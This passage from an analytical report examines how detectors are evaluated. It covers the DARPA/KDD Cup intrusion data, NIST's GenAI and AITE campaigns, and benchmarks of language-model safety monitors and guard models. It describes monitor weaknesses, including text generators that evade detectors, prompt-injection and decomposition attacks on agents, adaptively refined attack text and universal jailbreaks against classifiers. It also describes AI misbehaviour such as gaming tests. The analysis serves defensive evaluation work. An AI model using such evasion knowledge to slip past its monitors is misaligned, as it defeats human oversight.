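McHugh's most serious objection concerns the background traffic. All false alarms come from it, but the organisers published no evidence that systems would respond to it as they would to real traffic. Real networks carry a lot of garbage from faulty software, including malformed packets and sudden floods that look just like attacks. McHugh found no sign that the organisers had included any of this garbage.

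McHugh also found no stated reason for the mix of attacks. The 1998 data contained 114 user-to-root attacks, 34 remote-to-local attacks, 99 denial-of-service attacks and 64 probes, although probes were by far the most common in practice. An overall detection rate based on that mix is a poor guide to performance in the field. Nearly all the attacks other than probes targeted a handful of machines. A team could have reduced its false alarms by watching only those machines, though McHugh does not accuse anyone of doing so.

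The organisers answered some of these criticisms. Lippmann and colleagues reported that they had matched the traffic volume, the mix of services and the variation over the day to measurements from a small Air Force base. They conceded that large sites carried far more traffic, but said the low volume was representative when the project began and kept the files small enough to download. They described the 1998 round as exploratory, and in 1999 they added training weeks without attacks, a written security policy and an analysis of each system's errors. They also acknowledged that low, steady traffic had probably helped keep false alarms down. Even so, Haines, Rossey and Lippmann still called both the traffic and the attacks realistic in *Extending the DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluations*.

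Matching averages does not settle McHugh's objection, because false alarms often come from unusual packets that hardly affect an average. Axelsson (1999) separately questioned the low false alarm counts in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. Developers had tuned their systems on training data very similar to the test data, so the test showed little about how the systems would handle unfamiliar harmless traffic.

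McHugh still called the programme the only large-scale attempt at objective evaluation he knew of. Several researchers credited it with much of their progress. Others complained that it had taken a third to a half of their effort for little or no benefit.

### A detector that reads one byte

Mahoney and Chan (2003), in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data*, showed how much the artificial traffic could distort results. They wrote a detector that should have been too simple to be useful. It reads one byte of the packet that opens each incoming connection and raises an alarm if that byte has a value that did not appear in the training data.

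They first ran the detector on the 1999 data, where 177 attacks were visible in the network recordings they used. Then they mixed in an equal duration of real traffic from their university department's server and ran the detector again. The table shows four of the bytes they tried.

| Byte | Attacks detected, simulated traffic | False alarms, simulated traffic | Attacks detected, mixed traffic | False alarms, mixed traffic |
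|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender's address, third byte | 79 | 43 | 0 | 0 |
| Sender's address, first byte | 64 | 41 | 4 | 0 |
| Time to live | 24 | 4 | 5 | 43 |
| Window size, high byte | 15 | 2 | 7 | 112 |

The detector found 45% of the attacks using the third byte of the sender's address, and it raised about four false alarms a day. The top four systems in the official evaluation had detected 40% to 55% of the attacks they were designed to find, with a limit of ten false alarms a day.

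The detector did well because only 29 outside addresses opened connections in the attack-free traffic, so an attacker's address was usually unfamiliar. Mahoney and Chan counted 24,924 such addresses on the university's server. A public website constantly gets new visitors, so a new address is not evidence of an attack. In mixed traffic, the first byte still revealed four attacks. These detections were real successes because the attacks used forged addresses from an unassigned range.

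The time-to-live byte is a counter that each router on a packet's path lowers by one. In many attacks its value was one lower than in normal traffic, probably because the organisers had generated the two on different machines. A detector could therefore learn to recognise the organisers' equipment.

The real traffic came from a single server and was mostly three years newer than the simulated traffic, so some of the contrast between them reflects a different place and time. However, the difference in the time-to-live counter does not depend on this comparison, because it is visible within the simulation.

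Mahoney and Chan proposed repairing the benchmark by keeping the simulated attacks and adding real background traffic. With the false alarm limit unchanged, one of their more sophisticated detectors detected 30 attacks, down from 87. By their own partly subjective criteria, the share of detections with a plausible basis rose from 56% to 83%. But the repair brings back the privacy problem that the simulation was meant to solve. If each laboratory adds its own private traffic, results cannot be compared across laboratories.

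With little effort, the host could use a similarly crude detector to check a monitor test set for the kind of giveaway that the spam track's organisers searched for in their altered mail. The host could test whether a program that uses only the length or punctuation of a prompt can separate harmful prompts from harmless ones.

### The KDD Cup data set

By the time of the report on the 1999 round, more than 90 sites had downloaded at least part of the 1998 data. A processed version reached a wider audience through KDD Cup 1999, a contest held by a data mining conference. The contest turned intrusion detection into a pattern classification task, and its data became a standard test for new classification methods.

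*KDD Cup '99 dataset (Network Intrusion) considered harmful* (Brugger, 2007) reports that numerous security researchers had told Brugger they would reject any paper based solely on the DARPA data. Data mining researchers still used the KDD Cup version widely, seven years after McHugh's critique, and Brugger lists five recent examples from peer-reviewed publications.

The data set had practical advantages that its critics could not offer in a replacement. It was free and labelled, and labels are very hard to obtain for real traffic because nobody knows the intention behind every connection. Public collections of real traffic omitted the contents of messages to protect privacy, which made them useless for many detectors. Researchers could also compare a new method's score with published ones, even if none of the scores predicted performance on a real network. Mahoney and Chan themselves kept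 working with the 1999 data because they had no alternative of similar size.

Brugger's letter overstates the time-to-live difference by describing it as present in all the malicious packets, but the detector that read only that byte found just 24 of the 177 attacks. Mahoney and Chan studied the 1999 data, so their measurements do not apply directly to the KDD Cup data, which came from 1998. McHugh's objection does apply directly, because it concerned the 1998 traffic.

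Brugger and a colleague tested the intrusion detector Snort on the DARPA data. They found that the data could still show whether a system detects the attacks it contains, but that the false alarm results were meaningless. Brugger nevertheless wrote a letter asking researchers to stop using the KDD Cup version altogether. The letter also called for warnings on the websites that hosted that version and asked reviewers to mark down or reject papers that relied on it alone.

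## NIST's current AI campaigns: GenAI and the AI Technology Evaluation

NIST has two open campaigns for current AI systems. In NIST GenAI, some teams build generators that write text, and others build detectors that try to tell it from human writing. The AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) runs general-purpose models on hidden data from fields such as genetics. Neither campaign tests monitors that detect harmful use. GenAI detectors classify text only by whether a person or a model wrote it, so a harmless news summary by a language model is a target and a nerve gas recipe typed by a person is a non-target. Both campaigns are still worth studying because they apply NIST's format to language models. Unlike the spam track, GenAI also has opponents who can respond to the detectors.

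### Generators against detectors

*2024 NIST GenAI (Pilot Study)* (Iyer, Seo and colleagues, 2025) describes the pilot that began GenAI in April 2024. Each generator received a topic and about 25 newswire articles on it, and had to write a summary of at most 250 words. Detector teams received these summaries mixed with human-written ones, but not the source articles. Detectors gave each summary a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores meaning that a language model was more likely to have written it. The primary metric was the AUC.

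Generator and detector teams took turns. For the first detector round, NIST produced the machine text itself with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which are now several generations old. The generator teams' first entries went into the second test set and their later entries into the third. Both sides could see their scores and rework their systems between rounds.

| Detector round | Topics | Machine summaries | Human summaries | Teams | Submissions |
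|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 64 | 40 | 11 | 50 |
| 2 | 25 | 430 | 100 | 8 | 137 |
| 3 | 45 | 1,503 | 180 | 7, including NIST | 161 |

Although 172 organisations registered, only six generator teams and 11 detector teams took part, and only three of the generator teams returned for a second round. Four teams took part as both generators and detectors, and NIST left out the pairings of a team's detector with its own generator.

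In the first round, detection AUCs ranged from 0.34 to 1. GPT-4's summaries were not significantly harder to detect than GPT-3.5's. In the later rounds, a few generator entries evaded most detectors, and a few detectors detected text from nearly every generator.

Iyer and colleagues show the most deceptive generators mainly in colour charts, but they also list 27 extreme pairings of a generator with a detector from the third round. In each, the detector had an AUC of 0.5 or less and rated the machine text as almost certainly human. Two generator teams, classed by NIST (2025) as one academic and one industry, account for 22 of the 27. The industry team submitted more than half of all generator entries, so its share partly reflects volume. The academic team had only five entries, and four of them are on the list. The count is a rough guide, because eight of the pairings involve four submissions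 with identical results from one detector team.

A detector that does well on some entries can fail on others from the same team. One had an AUC of 0.997 on seven of the industry team's entries and 0.497 on two others. The published figures fit a detector that gave almost every summary a score of 0 or 1, catching every summary in some entries and none in others, and that wrongly gave a 1 to one of the 180 human summaries.

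In the most lopsided pairing of generator and detector, the AUC was 0.008. The detector separated machine text from human text almost perfectly but scored the two the wrong way round, so reversing its scores would have given an AUC of 0.99. The generator's text therefore evaded detection while remaining distinguishable from human writing. This result is based on only ten machine summaries.

A generator can evade detection without writing well. It could, for example, copy sentences from the source articles, which people wrote. NIST's software measured the summaries' quality by comparing them with the articles, but Iyer and colleagues judge the generators only by how the detectors responded. A campaign for monitors would need to check that a disguised request both gets past the monitor and gets a harmful answer from the model.

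### Did the detectors improve?

The share of submissions with an AUC close to 1 rose with each round. Iyer and colleagues take this as a sign that detectors improved, but note that the test sets differed.

Other explanations are possible. Five of the 11 detector teams had dropped out by the third round, and they may have been the weaker ones. A single team made 92 of the 161 submissions in that round, so the distribution largely reflects that team's work. The second test set also contained all of the first, and the third reused much of the second. Teams never saw the correct labels, but NIST's platform automatically scored each upload and showed the team its results. A team that uploads dozens of variants can learn a lot about a test set this way, which is one reason NIST limits face recognition developers to one submission every four months.

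Rerunning the first-round detectors on the third test set would have helped settle the question, but NIST could not do that itself because the teams had sent only scores, not their software.

The number of topics limits the results further. The human summaries came in groups of four on the same topic, so they were not fully independent. With 180 human summaries, a single false alarm is a rate of 0.56%. One of NIST's secondary measures was the share of machine text caught at a false alarm rate of 10%. In the third round, that rate meant 18 human summaries wrongly flagged, fewer than the 30 errors in Doddington's rule. All the texts were news summaries written entirely by a person or entirely by a machine, whereas much real text mixes the two.

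### The Brier score

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so NIST also reported the Brier score, which treats each score as the probability that a text is machine-written. The Brier score is the average squared difference between that probability and the correct answer, which is 1 for machine text and 0 for human text, so lower is better. For a machine-written summary, the squared difference is 0.01 if the detector gives it a score of 0.9, 0.25 if the score is 0.5, and 0.81 if the score is 0.1.

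Iyer and colleagues calculate this average separately for machine text (BrierT, for targets) and human text (BrierN, for non-targets). The combined score is

BS = λ · BrierT + (1 − λ) · BrierN,

where λ is the target prior. They remark that λ is seldom known in practice, and follow custom in setting it to ½.

Separate scores for machine texts (BrierT) and human texts (BrierN) reveal faults that a single average can hide when the test set is unbalanced. Machine texts made up 89% of the third test set, so a detector that gave every summary a score of 1 would have had an average squared error of only 0.11. A detector that gave every summary a score of 0.5, indicating complete uncertainty, would have had a higher error of 0.25. The first detector's BrierT of 0 and BrierN of 1 show that it gets every human text wrong. Separate scores also make generators easier to compare, because BrierN depends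 only on the human texts and stays the same whichever generator produced the machine texts.

The table shows four submissions from the first round.

| Submission | Machine text from | AUC | BrierT | BrierN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | GPT-4 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.051 |
| 10 | GPT-4 | 0.968 | 0.019 | 0.234 |
| 37 | GPT-4 | 0.986 | 0.138 | 0.011 |
| 15 | GPT-3.5 | 0.482 | 1.000 | close to 0 |

Submission 10 ranked the texts well but was badly calibrated. It gave human summaries scores that were far too high, with a root mean square of 0.48. A user who took those scores as probabilities would have suspected many innocent writers. Submission 37 instead scored machine text too low.

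Submission 15 gave every summary, human or machine, a score of zero or very nearly zero, so its BrierT is the worst possible and its BrierN is almost perfect. A detector with scores this low can still rank texts well. If it had given every machine summary 0.002 and every human one 0.001, its AUC would have been 1 and its BrierT still 0.996, and a user could have separated the two groups by moving the threshold to 0.0015. But submission 15 had an AUC of 0.48, so it ranked the texts no better than chance, and changing the threshold would not have helped. It came from the same team as submission 12, the best in the table. NIST's software checked for submissions in which all scores were identical, but scores that were close to zero and differed slightly would pass that check.

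NIST uses the Brier score to check calibration, but the score also depends on how well a detector ranks texts. If half the texts are machine-written, a detector that always answers 0.5 is perfectly calibrated but can't tell the texts apart, and its Brier score is 0.25 rather than a perfect 0. The gap between actual and minimum detection cost in NIST's speaker evaluations isolates calibration much better.

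The Brier score is also a weak guide when targets are rare. Suppose a detector gives a score of 1 to 1% of human texts and 0 to the rest. Its BrierN is 0.01, which would have looked excellent in the pilot. With one target in 10,000 texts, the detector would raise about 100 false alarms for every target. The Brier score also caps the penalty for a confident mistake at 1, whereas the C_llr penalty has no upper limit.

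### The 2026 text challenge

In the pilot, teams downloaded the test summaries and uploaded their scores. For the next text challenge, NIST (2026) plans to run the teams' software on its own machines instead. Generator and detector teams must submit a container, a package that holds a program and everything it needs to run, including the model's weights. By default, NIST runs it with no network connection. The program can read from one folder and write to another, and must always give the same output for the same input. NIST disqualifies teams whose software tries to bypass the isolation or leak data. The test set stays hidden throughout, and NIST reserves the right not to release it in full afterwards.

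The plan makes an exception for systems built around a commercial model. These systems may connect only to models on an approved list that NIST will publish, such as GPT and Claude on Microsoft's Azure service or Gemini on Google's. Test material would probably leave NIST's machines, so the isolation is weaker than in the face recognition tests.

Only models from US organisations are eligible, and they can't be derived from a foreign model. A campaign for monitors with the same rule would exclude Qwen3Guard and every other guard model built on a Chinese base model.

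The plan also adds a third role, the prompter. Prompter teams write two sets of instructions for the generators, one meant to produce accurate text and the other to produce misleading text that the public would find believable. Each generator team must register jointly with a prompter. Detectors must also predict what proportion of the public would believe a text's main message. NIST hopes that the misleading texts will help developers train detectors to recognise such narratives. These texts are the closest GenAI comes to harmful content, but detectors do not have to say whether a text is misleading.

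NIST has defined a generator's success in two ways. In the plan, a generator does best when detectors have an AUC near 0.5 and a Brier score near 0.25. If detectors rate its text as more human than real human writing, the plan treats this as a sign of "over-deception", not success. On the challenge's web page, NIST's *GenAI*, any AUC of 0.5 or less and any Brier score of 0.25 or more count as success. The pilot's generator that held a detector to an AUC of 0.008 would do very well under the second rule and poorly under the first. The plan's rule is better, because a detector could recognise such text by reversing its scores.

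The web page has the better rule for believability, which is that a detector's score should match the proportion of people who believe the text. Under the plan, detectors earn credit for giving low believability scores to misleading text, even though the task is to predict what the public will believe. A detector would therefore lose credit for correctly predicting that a falsehood would convince most readers. NIST described the plan as preliminary and intended to revise it after discussions with the registered teams.

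Neither version sets a cost function or a target prior for ranking detectors. The main measures are the AUC and the Brier score, which do not specifically reward good performance at very low false alarm rates. Readers will not be able to tell which detector works best at those rates unless NIST also publishes the ROC curves.

NIST will name the teams in its report, but they may not advertise their standing or claim NIST's endorsement. Under the programme's general rules, participants may use its data only for noncommercial research, may not share the data, and must stop using them when a challenge ends. If teams comply, a flawed data set cannot stay in circulation for years the way the KDD Cup data set did.

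The challenge is running late. NIST originally planned two scored phases, the second ending on 30 October 2026. Its revised schedule included a practice run in September and October but no dates for either scored phase. According to NIST's latest programme page, the practice submissions will be available soon, and no results are listed. The page also lists an image watermark challenge launching in October and plans for image and audio challenges.

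### The AI Technology Evaluation

NIST (2026) announced the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) on 27 July 2026. It has two kinds of participant. A data provider supplies a data set that nobody else can get and a task to perform on it, and learns how leading models do. A model provider submits a model and learns how it compares with others on data that cannot have been in its training set. The data-provider track is open to any field, so someone could in principle propose a test of monitors.

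The road map from NIST (2026) divides the programme into four phases. In the first, NIST will accept very few new tests and models while it works out its procedures with outside partners. The second adds a small number of tests and aims for variety, the third expands the programme to large numbers of tests, and the fourth continues that growth indefinitely. NIST eventually wants hundreds of tests and enough security for sensitive but unclassified government data. It gives no dates for the phases, whose timing depends on its capacity and on how many organisations take part. A public leaderboard will show each model's name, scores and margins of uncertainty.

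AITE started with three tasks, all of which require a model to interpret images:

- NIST's *Quantum Dot Control* (2026) concerns tiny semiconductor structures that trap single electrons. From an image of electrical measurements, the model gives the probabilities that it shows no dot, one dot or two.
- In NIST's *Human Genome Variant Curation* (2026), the model sees an image of DNA sequencing data with a list of supposed genetic variants, and must say whether the whole list is correct.
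- NIST's *Public Safety Visual Event Recognition* (2026) supplies three frames from a scripted video and asks whether they show an emergency or similar event.

According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, testing was due to begin in August 2026. So far, NIST's *AITE Test Results* lists only one system, Example Model 1, which NIST's *AITE Overview* describes as an open-source model from autumn 2025. The last column of the table gives the score of a system that ignores the images. That system answers one third for each quantum dot state, gives the same answer to every genome question, and never reports an event. Lower scores are better on all three tests.

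| Test | Trials | Metric | Example Model 1 (95% interval) | Ignoring the images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots | 641 | Mean squared error | 0.27 (0.24 to 0.30) | 0.22 or less |
| Genome variants | 10,000 | Average of miss and false alarm rates | 0.56 (0.55 to 0.57) | 0.50 |
| Public safety events | 3,000 | Normalised detection cost | 0.07 (0.03 to 0.10) | 1.00 |

On two of the three tests, the model did worse than the system that ignores the images. NIST's published results include this comparison only for the third test, where it is built into the normalised cost. NIST warns readers not to expect similar performance on new data or tasks.

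The public safety test uses the same normalised cost function as the speaker evaluations, and its specification retains a phrase about matching individuals. NIST assumes that 1% of trials are events and sets the cost of a miss at 1 and that of a false alarm at 20. The resulting β is 20 × 99, or 1,980, about twice the strictest value in speaker recognition. In the specification, a false alarm means that a dispatcher looks at some images unnecessarily, and a miss means that the system fails to alert the dispatcher to a real event. NIST does not explain why a false alarm should be 20 times as bad as a miss. With the two costs swapped, β would be about 5.

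The test is also far too small for a β of 1,980. Even if all 3,000 trials were non-events, one false alarm would add 0.66 to the score. Example Model 1 scored 0.07, so unless NIST used different weights from those it published, the model made no false alarms and missed about 7% of the events. Its true false alarm rate could still be 0.1%, since a model with that rate has about a 5% chance of making no false alarms in 3,000 non-events. That rate would add about 2 to the score, making the model much worse than one that never reports anything.

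The published interval of 0.03 to 0.10 does not reflect this. NIST calculates it by bootstrapping, which means drawing repeated random samples from the test's own results, so if the results contain no false alarms, the samples can't either. By Doddington's rule, measuring a false alarm rate of one in 1,980 would take about 59,000 non-events.

Because the model outputs only yes or no, NIST cannot draw a DET curve, find the minimum detection cost or apply a different threshold for a user who weighs misses and false alarms differently. NIST already asks for probabilities in AITE's quantum dot test, so it could ask for them in the public safety test too.

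## How language-model monitors are measured now

Most public tests of monitors are one-off studies. A research group gathers harmful and harmless texts, often from older public datasets, runs a set of monitors on them and publishes the scores. The monitors' developers submit nothing and cannot choose a threshold for the test. NIST's campaigns suggest five things to look for in such a study: a stated target prior, a cost function, hidden test data, thresholds fixed before anyone sees the answers, and harmless traffic like what a monitor would process in use.

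### Recall, F1 or both error rates

Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, ran 14 freely available guard models on 79,331 texts. They ranked the models by recall because they consider missing harmful content riskier than flagging safe content. Alibaba's Qwen Guard came first with a recall of 84%, but its recall and precision imply that it also flagged about 46% of the safe texts. A program that flagged every text would have ranked first, with a recall of 100%.

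Qwen Guard's first place depends on one labelling choice. The model answers "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial", and Harsh and colleagues counted "controversial" as unsafe. If they had counted it as safe, recall would have fallen to 47%, the false alarm rate to about 7%, and the model to tenth place. Ranking by recall places the model higher at the operating point that flags more content. Harsh and colleagues argue that the extra harmful content caught outweighs the extra false alarms. They do not list false alarm rates, and those of other models are hard to calculate from the published results. For NVIDIA's Nemotron guard, the false alarm rate is 31% when calculated from recall and precision, but 39% when calculated from the published confusion matrix.

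About 85% of the texts, including every safe one, came from a collection of naturally occurring snippets that an automatic tool had scored for toxicity. Only 257 came from the two collections of harmful requests written to test language models. Qwen Guard caught 55% of the 154 requests from one of these, StrongREJECT, while each of the next four models in the ranking caught all of them. An operator worried about dangerous requests could reasonably prefer any of those four.

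Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* describes a comparison made in partnership with NVIDIA, whose guards were among those tested. Artificial Analysis says it carried out the analysis independently. Each model labelled 7,232 prompts from three public sets, and the headline score is the average of the three F1 scores. The largest set, ToxicChat, consists of real prompts to a public chatbot, about 7% of them toxic. XSTest mixes unsafe prompts (44% of the set) with safe ones that sound dangerous. The invented monitor from the first section, with a miss rate of 20% and a false alarm rate of 5%, would have an F1 of about 0.65 at ToxicChat's mix and 0.86 at XSTest's, and the average of the two would not describe its performance in any particular use.

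Artificial Analysis also plots recall against the share of safe prompts each model allows. Some models catch more harmful prompts while others allow more safe ones, so Artificial Analysis doesn't name one guard as best for every purpose. It also timed each model on 450 prompts, since a guard can delay every request. Few of the other studies report speed.

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports the miss rate and the false alarm rate separately. It tests whether monitors can detect misbehaviour by a language model itself, such as writing insecure code, giving in to a misleading hint or gaming a test. The benchmark has 3,010 samples in pairs, each with a bad and a good response to the same task. Across 22 language models used as monitors, miss rates ran from under 10% to about 70%, and models with fewer misses tended to have more false alarms (a correlation of −0.54). Each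 monitor answered only yes or no, so when one has fewer misses but more false alarms than another, the results cannot show which has the better curve of misses against false alarms.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether training a monitor on one kind of misbehaviour helps it detect others. After they trained a small Qwen monitor on insecure code, its miss rate on such code fell from 59% to zero, with a false-alarm rate of 3%. But its miss rate on code written to game tests rose to 86%. A benchmark limited to the kind of misbehaviour used in training would have shown only the improvement.

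An explicit cost function appears in work by Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, which draws about 1,400 items from seven older benchmarks, half of them harmful. Two of the general-purpose models tested fail in opposite ways. Llama-3.1-8B flags 85% of harmless items, and OLMo-2-7B misses 54% of harmful ones. To compare models, Hu computes

R = (1 − π) · FA + π · λ · Miss,

where π is the share of harmful content and λ is the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm. This is NIST's detection cost function with the cost of a false alarm set to 1. Hu varies both parameters and finds that the best model changes with them. OLMo-2-7B is preferable when 5% of the content or less is harmful, for example, and a higher cost for misses favours models that miss less.

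Hu's comparison lacks NIST's reference point, a system that never flags anything. If 5% of content is harmful and misses and false alarms are weighted equally, that system has a detection cost of 0.05. OLMo-2-7B, with a false alarm rate of 9.8% and a miss rate of 54.1%, has a cost of 0.12, and Qwen2.5-32B, the best model overall, has a cost of 0.18. An operator in these conditions should therefore run neither model at its default threshold.

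### Labels that follow written policies

Developers train guard models to catch different things, so a low score can mean poor detection or a different policy. To address this, *GuardSet-X* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) takes over 1,000 rules from more than 150 real policy documents in eight fields, including finance, law and education. Language models with few safeguards wrote texts that break a given rule, and further prompting produced safe texts on the same topic. The set has more than 100,000 items, each tied to a rule that a reader can look up.

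Kang and colleagues ran 19 guards and reported F1, recall and the false alarm rate. Performance varied widely by field. Llama Guard 4 caught 76% of the violations in cybersecurity and 3% of those based on the GDPR, the European data protection law. The smaller version of Google's ShieldGemma caught none in finance or law, unsurprisingly, since its own policy covers only four types of harm. The benchmark is therefore a better measure of which policies a guard covers than of how well it detects what it was built to detect.

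The pairs are a demanding test because a guard cannot rely on the topic to tell a violation from a safe text. But models wrote both halves, and the safe texts all closely resemble violations, so the false alarm rate on them may be far from the rate on ordinary traffic. Kang and colleagues also added attack text that they refined using the guards' responses, and most guards remained vulnerable. Refining attacks this way is closer to what an adaptive attacker would do than reusing a fixed list of old jailbreaks.

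### A flag at the right moment

All these studies test whether a monitor can recognize harmful text. *TRACE* (2026) separates the prompt, the model's reasoning and the final response, and measures false-positive and false-negative rates on each. The operator of an agent that sends emails and moves files also needs to know whether the monitor flags a harmful action before it causes damage.

*StepShield* (2026) is an earlier benchmark that accounts for timing. Its best monitor, a language model acting as judge, caught 95.4% of the agents that went astray, with a false alarm rate of 5.6%. Because 8.1% of the agents in the test went astray, these rates mean that about 60% of the monitor's flags were correct. *StepShield* calls that base rate realistic, but if one agent in 1,000 went astray, fewer than 2% of the flags would be correct.

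Pramod and colleagues define timing more strictly, using a harm window. The window opens when the agent first commits to anything harmful and closes when it makes the tool call that carries out the attacker's overall goal. In the password theft described in the first section, the window runs from message 25 to message 68. A monitor gets full credit for a harmful conversation if its first flag falls inside the window, and no credit if it first flags the conversation earlier, later or not at all.

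The benchmark has about 6,200 transcripts covering two kinds of attack, decomposition and prompt injection. It includes 582 decomposition attacks, 583 harmless counterparts and 582 harder versions with unrelated harmless requests mixed in. Another 1,644 transcripts copy a harmful conversation up to some point, after which the agent refuses. The remaining 2,828 involve prompt injection, where a tool returns text containing an attacker's instruction. The agent obeys the instruction in about two thirds of these and refuses it in the rest, which count as harmless.

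Pramod and colleagues tested 17 configurations: 14 prompts for general-purpose models, Llama Guard 4 with two policies, and Qwen3Guard. The prompted monitors rate suspicion from 1 to 10 as the conversation unfolds. The table covers four of them, all running on Google's Gemma 4. Recall and timed credit are the highest shares each monitor can reach with a false alarm rate of at most 10%.

| What the monitor judges | AUC, decomposition | Recall | Timed credit | AUC, injection | Recall | Timed credit |
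|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message, seen alone | 0.90 | 78% | 33% | 0.92 | 82% | 62% |
| The intent of the whole conversation | 0.96 | 96% | 17% | 0.52 | none | none |
| The agent's current action, given the whole conversation | 0.95 | 94% | 43% | 0.99 | 100% | 95% |
| Quotes that a second prompt extracts from the conversation | 0.95 | 93% | 50% | 0.99 | 100% | 90% |

On decomposition attacks, the monitor with the highest AUC in the table has the worst timing. This is possible because the AUC depends only on the highest score in each conversation. Suppose no harmless conversation scores above 6. In a harmful one, the score reaches 7 at message 8, the window opens at message 15, and the score reaches 9 at message 16. The monitor separates this conversation perfectly from the harmless ones. But with a threshold of 7, it flags message 8, which is too early for timed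 credit. A threshold of 8 would fix this case but miss any harmful conversation whose score peaks at 7.

Nearly all the lost credit came from early flags. Many marked preparatory steps that did no direct harm, and the monitor that judged the whole conversation often flagged the user's request just before the agent acted on it. Allowing flags up to four messages early raised timed credit by 14 to 27 percentage points for the five monitors examined.

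Pramod and colleagues count early flags as failures because such flags would interrupt agents too readily. This choice is debatable, because a flag one message early still stops a real attack, and the false alarm rate already penalises monitors that interrupt harmless work. Timed credit is best read as a measure of whether a monitor responds to what the agent does, and is a weaker guide to how much harm the monitor would prevent. The separate shares of early, timely and late flags, which Pramod and colleagues also plot, are more useful to an operator than the single score.

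The design also explains the AUC of 0.52 on prompt injection. The attacker's instruction appears in both harmful and harmless transcripts, so a monitor that judges the content of the conversation has little basis for telling them apart. No threshold brought its false alarm rate below 63%. Many of the conversations counted as false alarms contain an attack that the agent resisted, and a security team might well want to know about them.

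Some of the results are optimistic because Pramod and colleagues chose each threshold on the same harmless conversations they used for scoring. When they set the thresholds on separate data, timed credit for the Gemma monitors on decomposition attacks fell by about 12 percentage points on average. The start of each window is also uncertain. A language model chose it, and when a different model did the same for 40 transcripts, the two picked the same message only 67.5% of the time. Gemma also wrote every agent reply and simulated every tool.

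### What Anthropic measures on its own traffic

Only developers can run a monitor on real conversations. The most detailed figures are for Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, guard models trained on synthetic examples generated from a written set of rules. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared four versions that screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

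The oldest version of the monitor has one classifier for the prompt and another for the answer. In the second version, a classifier reads the answer together with the prompt. The third adds a classifier that needs less compute, which screens all traffic and passes about 10% of it to the more compute-intensive one. In the fourth, the first screen is a linear probe, a very simple classifier that reads the protected model's internal activations and so needs almost no extra compute.

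| Version | Attack attempts | Serious vulnerabilities found | Computing cost, relative to the oldest | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Prompt and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The refusal rate for the newest version, 0.05%, comes from a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, ending on 1 January 2026. The classifiers ran in shadow mode, meaning that they scored conversations without blocking any. Nobody labelled the conversations, so the figure is the share of all traffic flagged, not of harmless traffic alone. If nearly all the traffic is harmless, the false alarm rate cannot be much above 0.05%, which is 200 times lower than the limit Pramod and colleagues used.

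Cunningham and colleagues contrast this 0.05% with the 0.38% reported for the original system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Their table lists 0.073% for the previous generation, so the improvement over that system is much smaller. The two intermediate versions refused less traffic than the newest one. The clearest gain is the reduction in computation.

Anthropic measured misses by paying people to try to break the system. They looked for a single method to make the model answer eight dangerous questions. A language model graded each answer against a list of points that a full answer would cover. A method counted as a serious vulnerability if it got more than five answers at least half as complete as an unprotected model's. Over an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks on the newest version, testers found one serious vulnerability, and no method worked on all eight questions.

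The counts are too small to rank the versions reliably. At the oldest version's rate, testers would expect to find 3.7 serious vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, but they would still have about a 12% chance of finding one or none if the attempts were independent. The attempts were not independent, and the protected models and the questions also changed between some versions. Outside the bounty programme, experts using automated tools and substantial effort found methods that worked universally against the third version. A determined attacker could therefore still succeed even when paid testers find few vulnerabilities.

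### Whether the scores can support a threshold

NIST required speaker recognition teams to submit calibrated scores so that anyone could compute the right threshold. Studies of guard models usually measure calibration with expected calibration error. To compute it, the tester groups predictions by stated confidence, compares the average confidence in each group with the share that were correct, and averages the gaps.

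In Hu's tests, all six general-purpose models were overconfident, and the four guards were better calibrated on average. Better calibration did not always mean better detection, however. OLMo-2-7B had the smallest calibration error among the ranked models, at 0.127, but the most misses. *Safety Reconstructed* similarly found that two guards, Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, were among the best classifiers, but their confidence was less reliable than that of the paper's own LLaDA-Guard. The paper also counted wrong decisions made with over 90% confidence, which matter more to an operator than the average gap between confidence and accuracy does.

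Hu used temperature scaling, which divides each model's log-odds by one constant, to reduce the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6. This method stretches or shrinks the scores but cannot shift them all up or down. Speaker recognition teams usually fitted a shift as well, and a model that flags 85% of harmless items needs one. Hu's conclusion that the choice of model sets the balance of errors holds only for a fixed threshold. An operator could use the confidence scores Hu released to try other thresholds for most of the models.

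These calibration figures also depend on the balanced test set. When half the set is harmful, a calibrated probability of 90% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 9. On a service where one prompt in 10,000 is harmful, the same ratio gives a probability of about 0.09%.

Some guards have no usable range of thresholds. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examines a guard for text and images that reasons in words before giving its verdict. Almost all of its scores (99.8%) were at zero or one, and it kept only about a tenth of its recall when the false alarm rate was held at 1%. A similar guard that gave its label directly had well-spread scores and a calibration error of 4.3%, which temperature scaling cut to 1.5%.

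Another approach avoids calibrated probabilities and guarantees an error rate instead. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, set a single threshold for a monitor that checks an answer or conversation as it unfolds. The operator takes n harmless examples, runs the monitor on each, and counts the number k on which it raises an alarm at any point. The chosen threshold is the most sensitive one for which

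(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε,

where ε is the highest acceptable false alarm rate. With 99 examples and a limit of 5%, at most four may trigger an alarm. A limit of 0.1% needs at least 999 examples, none of which may do so. The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, and a stricter version holds for all but a chosen small share of them.

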